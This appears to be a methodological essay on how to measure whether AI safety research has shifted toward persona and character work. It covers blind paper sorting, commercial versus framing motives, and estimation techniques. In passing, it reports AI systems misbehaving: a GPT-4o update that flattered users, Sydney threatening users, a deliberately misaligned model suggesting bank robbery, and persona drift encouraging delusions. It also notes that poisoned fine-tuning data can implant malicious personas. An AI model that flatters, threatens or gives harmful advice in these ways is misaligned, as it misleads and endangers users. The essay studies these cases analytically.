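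A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the study, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work. Capability and safety scores could then rise together even if the safety benchmark measured something distinct from capability. The commenter added that someone could lower the correlation by choosing models with strong safeguards. One of the study's authors agreed that the results depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a starting point for asking which problems will persist as models improve.

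Later studies support parts of the original finding but also show that such correlations can be fragile. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on several kinds of safety benchmark correlated more with capability than with other benchmarks for the same safety property. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A BBQ question may describe two people at a gym and ask which one is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label much better than any capability label.

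Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of an AI agent's actions. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models. Results from a few models are therefore not enough to justify removing a benchmark from a safety count.

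Work can lose the safety label too. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback began in a philosophical field loosely called "alignment" and became "a practical engineering discipline". Anthropic described character training as part of "alignment fine-tuning" when it introduced Claude 3, but Lambert covers it in a chapter on model character and products. Suppose a count includes 100 safety papers, 30 on human feedback and 10 on personas. If researchers do the same work but stop mentioning alignment in 20 of the human-feedback papers, the count falls to 80 and the persona share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

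A label's meaning can also change, as it has for "alignment". "Scalable oversight" originally meant supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but Ren and colleagues noted that researchers increasingly used the term for methods that improved performance in mathematics.

### A blind re-sorting test

To separate changes in content from changes in vocabulary, an analyst can have people sort old and new papers without knowing which are which:

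1. Write a rule about what a study does. For the running example, it could be that the study measures or changes a disposition that a language model shows across unrelated tasks. Decide in advance how to treat doubtful cases, and record the method and the question separately.
2. Draw random samples from the whole corpus in the first and last years. Samples drawn from search results would already favour some vocabulary. The Shallow Review's *Methodology* page, for instance, notes that some academics write "steerability" where others write "alignment".
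3. Replace "persona", "character", "constitution" and similar words with neutral descriptions. Remove names, dates, references and the names of models, because a mention of Llama 2 suggests 2023.
4. Shuffle the papers and have two people sort them independently. Ask them to guess each paper's year as well. If they usually guess right, the disguise has failed.
5. Report how often the two agreed, then have a third person settle the disagreements, also without seeing the dates.

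Suppose an analyst samples 200 papers from each year and gets these results, with every paper that uses persona vocabulary also meeting the rule:

| Share of papers | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use persona vocabulary | 5% | 20% | +15 points |
| Meet the content rule | 14% | 22% | +8 points |
| Meet the rule without the vocabulary | 9% | 2% | −7 points |

Persona vocabulary has become four times as common, but persona-related content has grown by only a little over half. Of the 15-percentage-point rise in vocabulary, eight points match a rise in content. The other seven come from papers of a kind that already existed but now use persona terms. Because the samples are small, the eight-point rise has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way.

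The two sorters' agreement needs care as well. Suppose each accepts 72 of the 400 papers and they disagree about 24. They agree on 94%, which sounds excellent, but two people who each accepted 18% of papers at random would agree about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.94 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The analyst should also check whether the disputed papers could reverse the trend. If 12 come from each year and the third person accepts half of each group, the totals are 28 papers in the first year and 44 in the last. Accepting all the disputed papers from the first year and none from the last would give 34 and 38. The rise would shrink from eight percentage points to two, but the trend would not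 reverse.

Blind sorting can't show who did the new work, so the last step is to look up the authors' earlier papers. Suppose the 44 papers in the last year all have different lead authors. Twenty were already doing similar work in the first year, 14 were working on other safety topics, and ten had published nothing on safety. Only the 14 are evidence of people switching to the topic. The analyst also has to check what the first year's 28 authors worked on later. If nine of them have left for other safety topics, the net gain from switching is five.

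Some authors announce that they are changing topics. Daniel Tan's website lists an essay on steering from November 2024 and "Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability" from December 2024. It then lists work on emergent misalignment from March 2025 and the case for persona research from December 2025. This sequence looks like a real change of topic, but the website shows selected essays, so the analyst would need a full list of publications to see how much the old and new work overlapped.

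### When a new name changes the work

A name can influence what people study next, so an analysis that sets aside the seven points of new vocabulary could miss part of their effect. Researchers who see sycophancy and hallucination as separate behaviours may try to reduce each one. If they see them as traits of a character, they may also ask what other characters a model can play and how it moves between them.

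The persona literature provides some evidence of this. Lambert describes a follow-up to the persona-vector work in which researchers extracted vectors for more than 275 roles, such as teacher and trickster. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual Assistant. The researchers could then reduce harmful answers by stopping the model from drifting too far from the Assistant during a conversation. The calculation came from earlier steering research, but comparing roles in this way makes little sense without the idea of a persona.

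Researchers can also adopt a popular name without changing their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The narrowest requires a claim about causes, while the broadest covers the whole field. The older research community eventually embraced the term, so some of the later growth in its use must have come from people who were already doing the work.

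Repeating the blind test in later years would help separate these effects. If the name redirected research, the content share should grow faster after the vocabulary spreads than before. The analyst could also check why later papers cite the work that introduced the name. A paper that takes its research question from that work is better evidence of the name's influence than one that borrows only the formula, which was already available in 2023.

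## Telling a change of ideas from a change of commercial need

Sorting old and new papers blind can show that persona-framed work grew, but not why. The usual explanation is that researchers stopped picturing advanced AI as a maximiser and started picturing it as a cast of characters. A sceptic could reply that companies started selling chatbots and needed them to behave well with customers. Both explanations predict more research on character, so an analyst has to look for where their predictions differ.

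### What each explanation claims

Each explanation is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A move toward persona-framed work is framing-driven if it would have happened without the product need. It is commercially driven if it would have happened without the change of view. A move can meet both conditions, one or neither:

| | Would have happened without the change of view | Would not have happened without it |
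|---|---|---|
| Would have happened without the product need | Either cause was enough, or something else was | Framing-driven only |
| Would not have happened without it | Commercially driven only | Needed both |

Suppose a lab's alignment researchers want to hire five people to study character because they believe models enact characters, and its product managers would have paid for the same five to reduce complaints about the chatbot's tone. Either reason alone would have been enough. Both teams can truthfully tell an analyst that they would have gone ahead without the other, so the question of which reason caused the hiring has no single answer. In the opposite case, the researchers have only a method and the managers only a budget, so neither team would have acted alone.

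A shift in research topics has at least two other possible causes. A new experimental finding can attract researchers who have no opinion about personas and no commercial motive. A funder's call for proposals can do the same. In 2024, a single call accounted for much of Open Philanthropy's spending on evaluations. Either cause can also work by changing researchers' views. If a surprising result persuades researchers that models enact characters, and they change topic because of it, the finding and the new view are both part of the same explanation.

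### Where the predictions differ

The persona case is hard because a company that sells an assistant and a researcher who thinks models enact characters want much of the same work, and could write the same job advertisement for it. Marks and colleagues describe the goal as assistants that are both useful and aligned with human values. The growing share of sales-related openings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that commercial pressure was rising in the same years.

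Still, the two explanations lead to different expectations on five points:

| | If ideas drove the move | If product needs drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | People who hold the persona view, whether or not they have a product | Companies, soon after a launch or a public complaint |
| Groups without products | Move at about the same time | Stay where they are, or follow the labs later |
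| Choice of subproblem | Malicious characters, or whether a model has goals of its own behind the character | Flattery, tone, and letting users choose a personality |
| Work that doesn't help sales | Continues | Shrinks when it starts to cost money |
| Which team owns the work | Alignment or interpretability | Product or post-training |

A new finding should lead to a burst of work on it within months, both at labs and elsewhere, while a call for proposals should lead to work mainly by the people it funds.

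### A timeline, with the reasons people gave

- September 2022: Janus published "Simulators", which Astral Codex Ten places just before the release of ChatGPT. The reason was conceptual: GPT didn't fit the existing categories of AI.
- June 2024: Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) explained the character training that the company had first used on Claude 3. Anthropic's reason was that a model's traits affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations. It called this work an alignment intervention and warned readers against seeing it as a product feature.
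- Early 2025: Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, as Wang et al. recount.
- April and May 2025: OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered users. The company's first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, stressed users' trust and long-term satisfaction. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.
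- June 2025: OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) accompanied the paper by Wang et al. on misaligned personas. The stated aims were to understand how training in one area changes behaviour in others, and to work toward an early warning system.
- January 2026: Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared 275 roles that a model can adopt with its usual Assistant. Anthropic gave as a reason that models sometimes drift away from the Assistant and do harm, for example by encouraging a user's delusions. Six days later the company released a new constitution for Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) described this as a bet that a model trained to reason about values will prove safer than one that only follows guardrails.
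- February 2026: Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model. They wanted a way to predict and control what AI assistants do.

### Testing the predictions

Janus's idea came before the boom in chatbots, so demand for chatbots can't have produced it. Demand could still explain why labs later spent money on it, since Anthropic had both the idea and a product by the time it trained Claude 3's character. A lab was also shaping an assistant character before Janus gave a general account of such characters. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Anthropic's Amanda Askell and others, who got a language model to act as an assistant by showing it 14 sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully.

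The order of research and product work also differs between companies. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes Anthropic as a longtime leader in character training, and Anthropic presented this work as alignment research from its first public account. At OpenAI, product work seems to have come first. The company released five major GPT-4o updates focused on personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and April 2025, all before its persona paper.

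The emergent misalignment result is a more likely cause of that paper than the sycophancy episode, even though the paper came out seven weeks after the withdrawal began. Wang et al. built directly on the result, repeating the effect in several subjects, with two training methods and on models without safety training. They probably started much of this work before late April. OpenAI also wrote that the original result had inspired a good deal of concurrent research in the interpretability community. This fits a burst of research driven by a finding, although Wang et al. do mention sycophancy in their introduction as an example of unwanted behaviour in released models.

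After the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that its release process had included no tests for sycophancy, although it was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch. The product failure clearly drove the new release tests, but the related research had begun earlier. An analyst who grouped both as "persona work at OpenAI" would wrongly look for a single cause.

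Groups without products also shifted their research. The Center on Long-Term Risk sells no chatbot, so its own product needs can't explain its persona agenda. It could still have followed the labs, which is important to consider when comparing groups with and without products.

The choice of subproblems somewhat supports the ideas explanation. Marks and colleagues spend much of their post on whether an AI assistant has any source of agency besides the character it plays. The answer matters for safety, but it's hard to see how it would sell more subscriptions. They also give advice that could cost a company money. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, and suggest that developers might have to give up some uses of AI that no plausible character would accept.

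Other subproblems fit both explanations. Lu et al. found that conversations about coding kept models close to the Assistant persona, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the model's nature made them drift. A company that cared only about selling coding tools would have little reason to study this drift, but a company whose chatbot encourages self-harm risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so it also has a commercial reason to protect users. Research on malicious personas has a product use too. Wang et al. point out that an attacker could plant bad examples in the data used to customise a company's model.

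Evidence of a change of ideas would be stronger if a lab had continued the work at the expense of sales. The timeline contains few such cases. OpenAI withdrew an update that had done well with test users, but it first explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to long-term satisfaction. That explanation is also consistent with a commercial motive. Anthropic wrote that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait in a model, but didn't describe a case in which it had accepted lower use as a result. Lu and colleagues' method of limiting drift cut harmful responses by roughly half with no loss of ability, so it didn't require a choice between safety and usefulness.

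Future models may provide a better test. Marks and colleagues warn that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less like characters. If experiments showed this had happened, researchers who took up work on character because they believed the persona account would probably move to other topics. Companies would still need their assistants to be polite and consistent, so commercially driven work on character would probably continue.

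Emergent misalignment research shows that work on a topic can continue without the persona account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues studied the effect through training dynamics, data and what the model was like beforehand. They found that a model's internal activations before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Researchers can study this whether or not they accept the persona account.

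Ownership of the work is the weakest of the five tests. Anthropic filed its 2024 post under "Alignment", and OpenAI filed its longer account of the sycophancy episode under "Product". OpenAI later published *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to its persona paper, on its alignment blog. These labels are consistent with Anthropic's work having begun as safety research and OpenAI's on the product side, but they may reflect only how each company organises its website. Ownership can also change because of an incident. In the May 2025 post, OpenAI said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

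### What stated reasons and citations can't show

Companies choose which reasons to publish. Anthropic benefits if readers see its work on character as a matter of principle, so its statement that character is not a product feature is weak evidence by itself. A reason deserves more weight when it's awkward for the company giving it. OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off, and that it launched anyway because users who tried the model liked it. This is good evidence that user approval drove the decision. Anthropic's admission that many people found Claude 3 more engaging is a smaller example. It shows that the company knew about the commercial benefit by June 2024, but not whether it expected one when it began the training.

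The reason for publishing may also differ from the reason for doing the research. Anthropic said it explained Claude's character because of general interest in it, which explains little about why the company hired people to work on it. Memory can also mislead, because people tend to remember their current view as older than it is. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues wrote that they had found the persona account useful "over the past few years", which could mean since 2022 or since 2024. Internal plans written at the time would be much better evidence.

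People can also describe the same event in the language of either explanation. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the company had released a model with "different goals than they want for it". Adler saw the flattering update as an alignment failure, and his word "goals" belongs to the older way of talking about AI. OpenAI first described the same behaviour as a problem with ChatGPT's default personality. A classifier could label the first description as maximiser-framed safety research and the second as product work on a persona.

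Citations are a poor guide to where an idea came from. Marks and colleagues cite Janus, along with five other works from 2022 to 2025, but this only shows that they knew of the essay by the time they wrote. Wang et al. don't cite Janus in their paragraph on earlier persona research, but this doesn't show that they reached the idea independently. They thank Sam Marks and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic for feedback, and both later helped write the post that cites Janus, so Wang et al. could have heard the idea in conversation. Researchers also tend to cite papers rather than forum posts, so a citation count would probably understate the influence of an essay like "Simulators".

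### Rating the companies' incentives

If a lab's stated reasons are unreliable, an analyst can ask what the lab stood to gain. In their 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues did this for each category of safety research. They considered whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. They gave written judgments instead of scores, which for six of the categories come to roughly this:

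| Category | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness to products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | May help avoid prohibited answers | Large: much more helpful models |
| Honest AI | More trust in the company | Binding rules unlikely soon | Significant: more reliable answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Weak with customers, but helps hiring | Could help meet rules on explaining decisions, or hasten such rules | Indirect, possibly significant |
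| Power-seeking tendencies | Fairly small for now | Hard to regulate directly | Could make models less useful |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Mainly among experts | No relevant rules known | Little, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Little, and could alarm people | Could encourage regulation or increase liability | Little |

Persona-framed work has no row of its own and would fall into several of these categories. Under honest AI, where the commercial incentive is strong, Delaney and colleagues discuss chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. They mention Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing Chat that threatened users in 2023, as a failure of robustness. Training a model to adopt a malicious character in order to study it is closest to the model organisms category, where the incentive is weak. A single rating for persona-framed work would hide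 these differences.

The ratings also led to testable predictions. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms to remain unattractive to companies in general, though they thought Anthropic might keep working on them. Nine months later, OpenAI published its persona paper, for which it had deliberately trained models to give bad advice. One model, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The paper's publication is evidence against commercial incentives being the whole explanation, unless the ratings missed an incentive such as protecting customers who train their own versions of a model.

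Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post about the study objected to both the paper count and the incentive analysis. One questioned the claim that research on model organisms would encourage regulation. If researchers tried to create misaligned models and found it difficult, the result would suggest that alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for new rules. The same commenter asked why control wasn't listed among the areas likely to need outside support, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have little reason to pursue it. The study's explanation was that labs would probably take up control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. This explanation fits poorly in an analysis of incentives because it predicts the effect of new findings.

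A more serious limitation for this purpose is that Delaney and colleagues left out the values of a company's leaders and staff. They weren't sure how a wish to reduce large-scale risks would affect the choice of topics, and they thought companies might become more driven by profit. They did suggest that the amount of interpretability research might reflect Anthropic's history and values more than general incentives, because Anthropic had written 12 of the 17 papers (their final total is 19, not 17). The framing explanation depends on beliefs about what makes AI safe, so ratings that exclude those beliefs can't show which explanation is right.

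The ratings also describe only September 2024. An incentive that was equally strong in 2022 and 2025 can't explain a rise between those years unless its effect was delayed, so an analyst needs evidence that the incentive changed. OpenAI provided some in 2025, when it reported 500 million weekly users and said that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been less common a year earlier. Both would have made a badly behaved personality more damaging to the company.

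### Comparing labs with groups that sell nothing

Another approach is to use groups without products as an estimate of what labs would have done without a product need. Suppose persona-framed work rises from 4% to 14% of safety projects at labs, and from 4% to 11% at nonprofits and universities that sell nothing. Labs gained ten percentage points and the other groups gained seven. The difference is

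(14 − 4) − (11 − 4) = 3 points

If everyone was exposed to the same ideas and findings, and only the labs had a commercial need, then seven points of the labs' rise would have happened without that need and three were caused by it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The calculation fails if the groups without products follow the labs. Part of their seven-point rise would then be an indirect result of the labs' commercial needs, and subtracting it would remove some of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Suppose these groups pick up a fraction *s* of whatever the product need adds at labs. Then

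commercial effect at labs = 3 / (1 − s)

| Fraction that outside groups pick up | Labs' rise due to product need | Labs' rise due to ideas and findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 points | 7 points |
| 25% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 6 points | 4 points |
| 70% | 10 points | 0 points |

The same two observed rises are therefore compatible with a move that was mostly about ideas and with one that was entirely commercial.

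The fraction is probably not zero, because outside researchers often study models that companies built to sell or to support their business. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Lu and colleagues used open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. If companies train their models to have stronger personalities, outsiders will find more about personality to study.

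The groups also share people. Lu and colleagues worked through the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a separate training programme for safety researchers. Anthropic presents the paper on its website, and MATS lists it as the work of its fellow Christina Lu. Counting the paper for both groups would make their trends look more alike than they are, but counting it for only one would hide the connection. Young researchers who hope to work at a lab also have a reason to choose topics that labs are hiring for.

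Funding also links labs and nonprofits. OpenAI helps pay for outside research through the Alignment Project, and large philanthropies may choose topics after talking to lab staff. A funder's call for proposals can also raise the share at nonprofits for the funder's own reasons. If the call added four points there and nothing at labs, the share at nonprofits would have risen by only three points without it, and the commercial effect would be seven points instead of three.

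The three-point difference can also overstate commercial influence. Labs might respond more strongly to the idea because some of its main advocates work there and can experiment on the company's own models. If ideas and findings alone would have raised the labs' share by nine points, compared with seven elsewhere, product need would account for only one point of the labs' ten-point rise. The difference is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for commercial influence.

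An analyst can learn more by dividing the outside groups' projects according to their ties to labs. Suppose half of the projects have a lab co-author, lab funding or a lab fellowship, and that the persona share has risen from 4% to 15% among these and from 4% to 7% among the rest. Using only the projects without ties as the comparison gives a commercial effect of 10 − 3 = 7 points. That could be too high, since researchers without lab ties may also have heard less about the persona account.

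Dates could also help. If product needs mattered most, persona-framed work should have grown faster at labs than elsewhere after OpenAI withdrew its update in April 2025. But the emergent misalignment result came out only a few months earlier and affected both groups, so yearly totals can't separate the two events. Monthly data might, if the analyst knew when each project started and not just when it was published. The samples would also have to be large, because with 200 randomly chosen projects per group in each year, chance alone could move the three-point difference by about 7.5 points in either direction.

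## Combining sources and reporting the uncertainty

A claim that persona-framed work has grown looks stronger if papers, grants and staff counts all show an increase. Their agreement adds less support if the same error could have produced all three increases.

Suppose each of two sources has an 80% chance of showing a rise if there was one and a 30% chance if there wasn't, and an analyst starts by giving a rise a 50% probability. If one source shows a rise, the probability goes up to 73%. If a second source with unrelated errors also shows a rise, the probability reaches 88%. But if the second source just repeats the first one's data, the probability stays at 73%.

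Epidemiologists have written rules for this kind of comparison, which they call triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend comparing approaches that address the same question but have unrelated biases, ideally in opposite directions. Researchers should state the expected direction of each bias and allow for differences in timing. Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't count as triangulation, because the dataset's errors affect them all. *Triangulation in biomedical research*, a 2025 commentary, similarly warns that misclassified outcomes in one data source can bias several methods in the same direction.

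### Which sources depend on which

Several of the sources on AI safety research have inputs in common:

| Source | Main inputs | Overlap with other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Shallow Review | arXiv searches, about 120 known researchers, forum posts, the 2024 list | Earlier editions, lab blogs, any list built from forum links |
| Corm's citation database | Papers citing about 350 that Claude found | Any list that favours well-known papers |
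| Conference tracker | Every paper accepted at three conferences | Many of the same papers, but a separate search |
| 2025 staff estimates | Team pages, LinkedIn, labs' agendas and publications | Lab publication counts |
| Grant databases | Funders' own records | Recipients' announcements, other funders' lists |
| 80,000 Hours job board | Employers' advertisements, chosen by editors | Labs' careers pages |

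The Shallow Review and Corm's database could both miss an academic whom forum users ignore and few safety papers cite. The conference tracker would include that person's accepted papers, so comparing either source with the tracker is a better check than comparing the two with each other.

Relabelling can distort nearly all the sources. If authors, grant applicants and recruiters all take up the word "persona", searches of papers, grants and job postings will all show a rise. Blind re-sorting can remove this error from a paper count, but an analyst would have to re-sort grants and postings the same way before counting them as separate evidence.

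Other errors probably have opposite effects. A count of lab blog posts is likely to overstate the growth of persona-framed work, because labs have opened new blogs and work on AI character makes good publicity. A count of conference papers by the same labs may understate it if researchers now post quick experiments on a blog instead of submitting them. If the persona share rises by 12 percentage points in the first count and 4 in the second, the true rise is between 4 and 12 points, provided the analyst is right about both biases. If the second count shows a fall instead, the range includes zero and the direction of the change is uncertain.

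Grants and papers may form another such pair. Coefficient Giving's grant records have been shorter since mid-2025, which could hide new persona grants, while the spread of persona vocabulary could inflate a keyword count of papers.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Two overlapping lists can also show roughly how many papers are on neither. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

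Suppose list A has 120 persona papers, list B has 80, and 40 are on both. List A therefore contains half of list B's papers. If list B is a fair sample of all persona papers, list A contains about half of those too, so there are about 240. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give the general derivation. With *N* for the unknown total:

A / N = both / B

N = A × B / both = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

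The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 different papers, which leaves 80 on neither list. A shortcut gives the same answer:

missed = (A − both) × (B − both) / both = 80 × 40 / 40 = 80

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the method to reports of randomised trials in one diabetes journal, searching first through the database Medline and then by hand. The overlap implied a total of about 160 articles, including two that both searches had missed (95% confidence interval zero to six). Their correction for small samples, applied to the lists of 120 and 80, gives a total of 238 and an interval of 197 to 279, which covers only chance variation. Webster and Kemp argue that the correction often gives too low an estimate, and their own formula gives 83 missing papers instead of 78.

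#### When both lists favour famous papers

The formula assumes that a paper on list B is no more likely than any other to be on list A. This is rarely true of research, because everybody finds the famous papers. Suppose there are really 420 persona papers:

| | Total | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous papers | 60 | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| Obscure papers | 360 | 72 | 40 | 8 |
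| All papers | 420 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The bottom row has the same list sizes and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 240, but the lists have missed 260 papers instead of 80. Famous papers make the overlap large, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each group separately gives 48 × 40 / 32 = 60 famous papers and 72 × 40 / 8 = 360 obscure ones, which add up to the correct total of 420. An analyst could group papers by citations or by where they appeared, though each group needs a reasonable overlap.

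Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, compared the papers that Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search listed as citing 150 well-cited works, and estimated that the web held 114 million scholarly documents in English. They called this a lower bound because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other.

Lists that specialise in different things cause the opposite error. A list of forum posts and a list of conference papers might share almost no entries, and the formula would then give a total that is far too high. The estimate should therefore cover only work that could have appeared on both lists.

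An analyst who can't remove the dependence between lists can still estimate a range for the number of missing papers by assuming limits on its strength. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops this approach. For two lists, one version uses the odds ratio, which is the odds that a paper on list B is also on list A, divided by the odds that a paper not on list B is on list A. The number of missing papers is the simple estimate multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is between one and four, the lists have missed between 80 and 320 papers, and the total is between 240 and 480. In the table above, the ratio is 3.25.

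To correct a share, the analyst has to estimate each topic separately. Suppose the lists of 120 and 80 cover all safety papers instead:

| | List A | List B | Both | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona papers | 30 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 40 |
| Other safety papers | 90 | 56 | 22 | 124 | 229 |

Persona papers make up 22.5% of those found but only 15% of the estimated total, because the lists cover personas much better than other subjects. If an earlier pair of lists had covered every subject equally well, comparing the raw shares would have shown a false rise.

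No version of the method can detect work that neither list could contain. An internal report at a lab can't appear in either an arXiv search or a conference archive, so the overlap between them holds no information about it. The bounds from publication rates are the only guide to such work. The same limit applies to checks within a single search. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records and found seven that belonged in the review. The team estimated that it had kept 98.6% of the relevant papers its searches returned, but noted that this figure doesn't cover papers the searches missed.

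### Lining up the dates

Sources can also disagree because they record the same project at different times. A lab may advertise a job in 2023 for work that begins in 2024 and reaches a conference in 2025. An analyst who compares all the sources for 2024 is then comparing projects that began in three different years.

Some of these delays are known. NeurIPS set a full-paper deadline of 6 May 2026, notified authors on 24 September and scheduled the conference to open on 6 December, seven months after the deadline. The delay between a grant and its papers is less certain. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only the papers from the first one to two years of recent US federal grants. Judging by older grants, a meaningful share of a grant's papers appears that early, but the rest come later. Nobody seems to have measured this delay for safety grants.

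*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measured the age of the newest language model tested in each of 1,845 publications. The median was 218 days for preprints, 504.5 for journal articles and 509 for conference proceedings. The preprints and proceedings are different studies, many of them on medicine, so the gap of almost ten months between them isn't the delay for a typical paper. A model's age also doesn't show when a project began, because a team may start late or add a newer model halfway through.

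The date when a journal receives a paper isn't a good substitute for a start date either. Among articles published after their newest model had a successor, 80.6% reached the journal when that successor was already out.

To align the series, the analyst estimates how far each record usually is from the start of the work and shifts it by that amount. Here is an example with assumed delays, in which authors post a preprint when they submit to a conference:

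| Record | Usual timing | Dates that cover work begun in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Job posting | 4 months before | September 2023 to August 2024 |
| Grant approval | 3 months before | October 2023 to September 2024 |
| Preprint | 9 months after | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Conference presentation | 16 months after | May 2025 to April 2026 |

For a single lab, the analyst can estimate the delays by tracing 10 or 20 projects through all their records. Delays vary between projects, so a sudden change in what people start working on will look gradual in the papers. The most recent work will also be missing from the papers. With these delays, conference papers presented by the end of 2026 cover work begun up to August 2025.

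A change in the delay between starting a project and posting its preprint can create a temporary trend. Suppose a lab starts ten persona projects and 90 others every year, evenly spaced, and each takes 12 months to become a preprint. AI agents then cut the delay to six months for persona projects only. In the transition year, the lab posts 18 months' worth of persona projects, which is 15 preprints, alongside the usual 90 others. The persona share rises from 10% to 14% and falls back the next year, even though the mix of projects the lab starts hasn't changed.

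### Asking researchers

Interviews and surveys can reveal abandoned projects and job changes that leave no public record. In 2024, someone returning to the Bay Area asked in the Slack channel of Constellation, a workspace for safety researchers, what had changed in technical safety since September 2023. The forum post *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* reproduces replies from five people, who mentioned growth in control, model organisms, sparse autoencoders, dangerous-capability evaluations, work on jailbreaks and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

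The poll picked up things that other sources miss. The first reply was "Control is on the rise", though the conference tracker contains very few control papers. Another person had heard rumours of unpublished failed experiments on scalable oversight. But the five respondents share a workspace, so they may have similar views of the field. A commenter noted that none of them had mentioned governments' growing concern about AI, and the person who ran the poll replied that the question had asked about technical developments. Nobody mentioned personas or character either, which is weak evidence that the subject wasn't yet prominent in that group.

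Larger surveys aren't necessarily independent of the other sources. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports how promising alignment researchers found various research directions from the 2023 Shallow Review's list. That list had no heading for character training, so the survey couldn't measure support for it as a separate direction. Respondents were good at predicting the community's overall views, which suggests that a few well-chosen people can describe what their colleagues think. But researchers may not spend their time on the directions they find most promising.

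The population surveyed also matters. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether the public debate reflected their opinions. This group is far broader than safety researchers, so the survey can't show how safety teams divide their work. CaML has used open forum polls to map disagreements among alignment researchers. Respondents to these polls are self-selected forum users, and the polls measure how strongly they believe a statement, not what they work on.

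Self-selection can easily distort a share. Suppose ten of a lab's 100 safety researchers work on personas. If 60% of them and 30% of the other researchers answer a survey about personas, six of the 33 respondents will work on personas, which is 18% rather than the true 10%.

A survey testing for a shift should ask the same people what they spent most of their time on in two specific months, using categories defined in advance. It should include former staff, since a survey of current staff misses people who left after the lab closed their project. Interviewers should ask about projects and dates before mentioning personas, and check the answers against old calendars or planning documents where possible.

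### A reporting template

Health researchers have a standard for reporting estimates that combine several sources. *Global estimates of country health indicators* describes GATHER, a checklist of 18 items that includes the population, the period, how researchers found the data and their rules for excluding some of it. A shorter list is enough for a claimed portfolio shift, and the analyst should write it down before collecting any data: the claim, the unit, the population, the taxonomy and the result that would count against the claim.

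Here is a completed example for an invented company, Lab X:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between July 2023 and July 2025, the share of Lab X's safety researchers working mainly on its models' character rose by at least five percentage points. |
| Unit | FTEs. The count excludes AI agents and computing power. |
| Population | All employees whose main job was safety research, whichever team they were in. This came to 60 FTEs in 2023 and 120 in 2025, according to the lab. |
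| Taxonomy, fixed in advance | Work that maps, chooses or stabilises a model's character, including emergent misalignment. Each person has one main topic. |
| Sources and coverage | Archived team pages, job histories and papers give a topic for 50 of 60 people in 2023 and 100 of 120 in 2025. Interviews with six former employees provide a partial check. |
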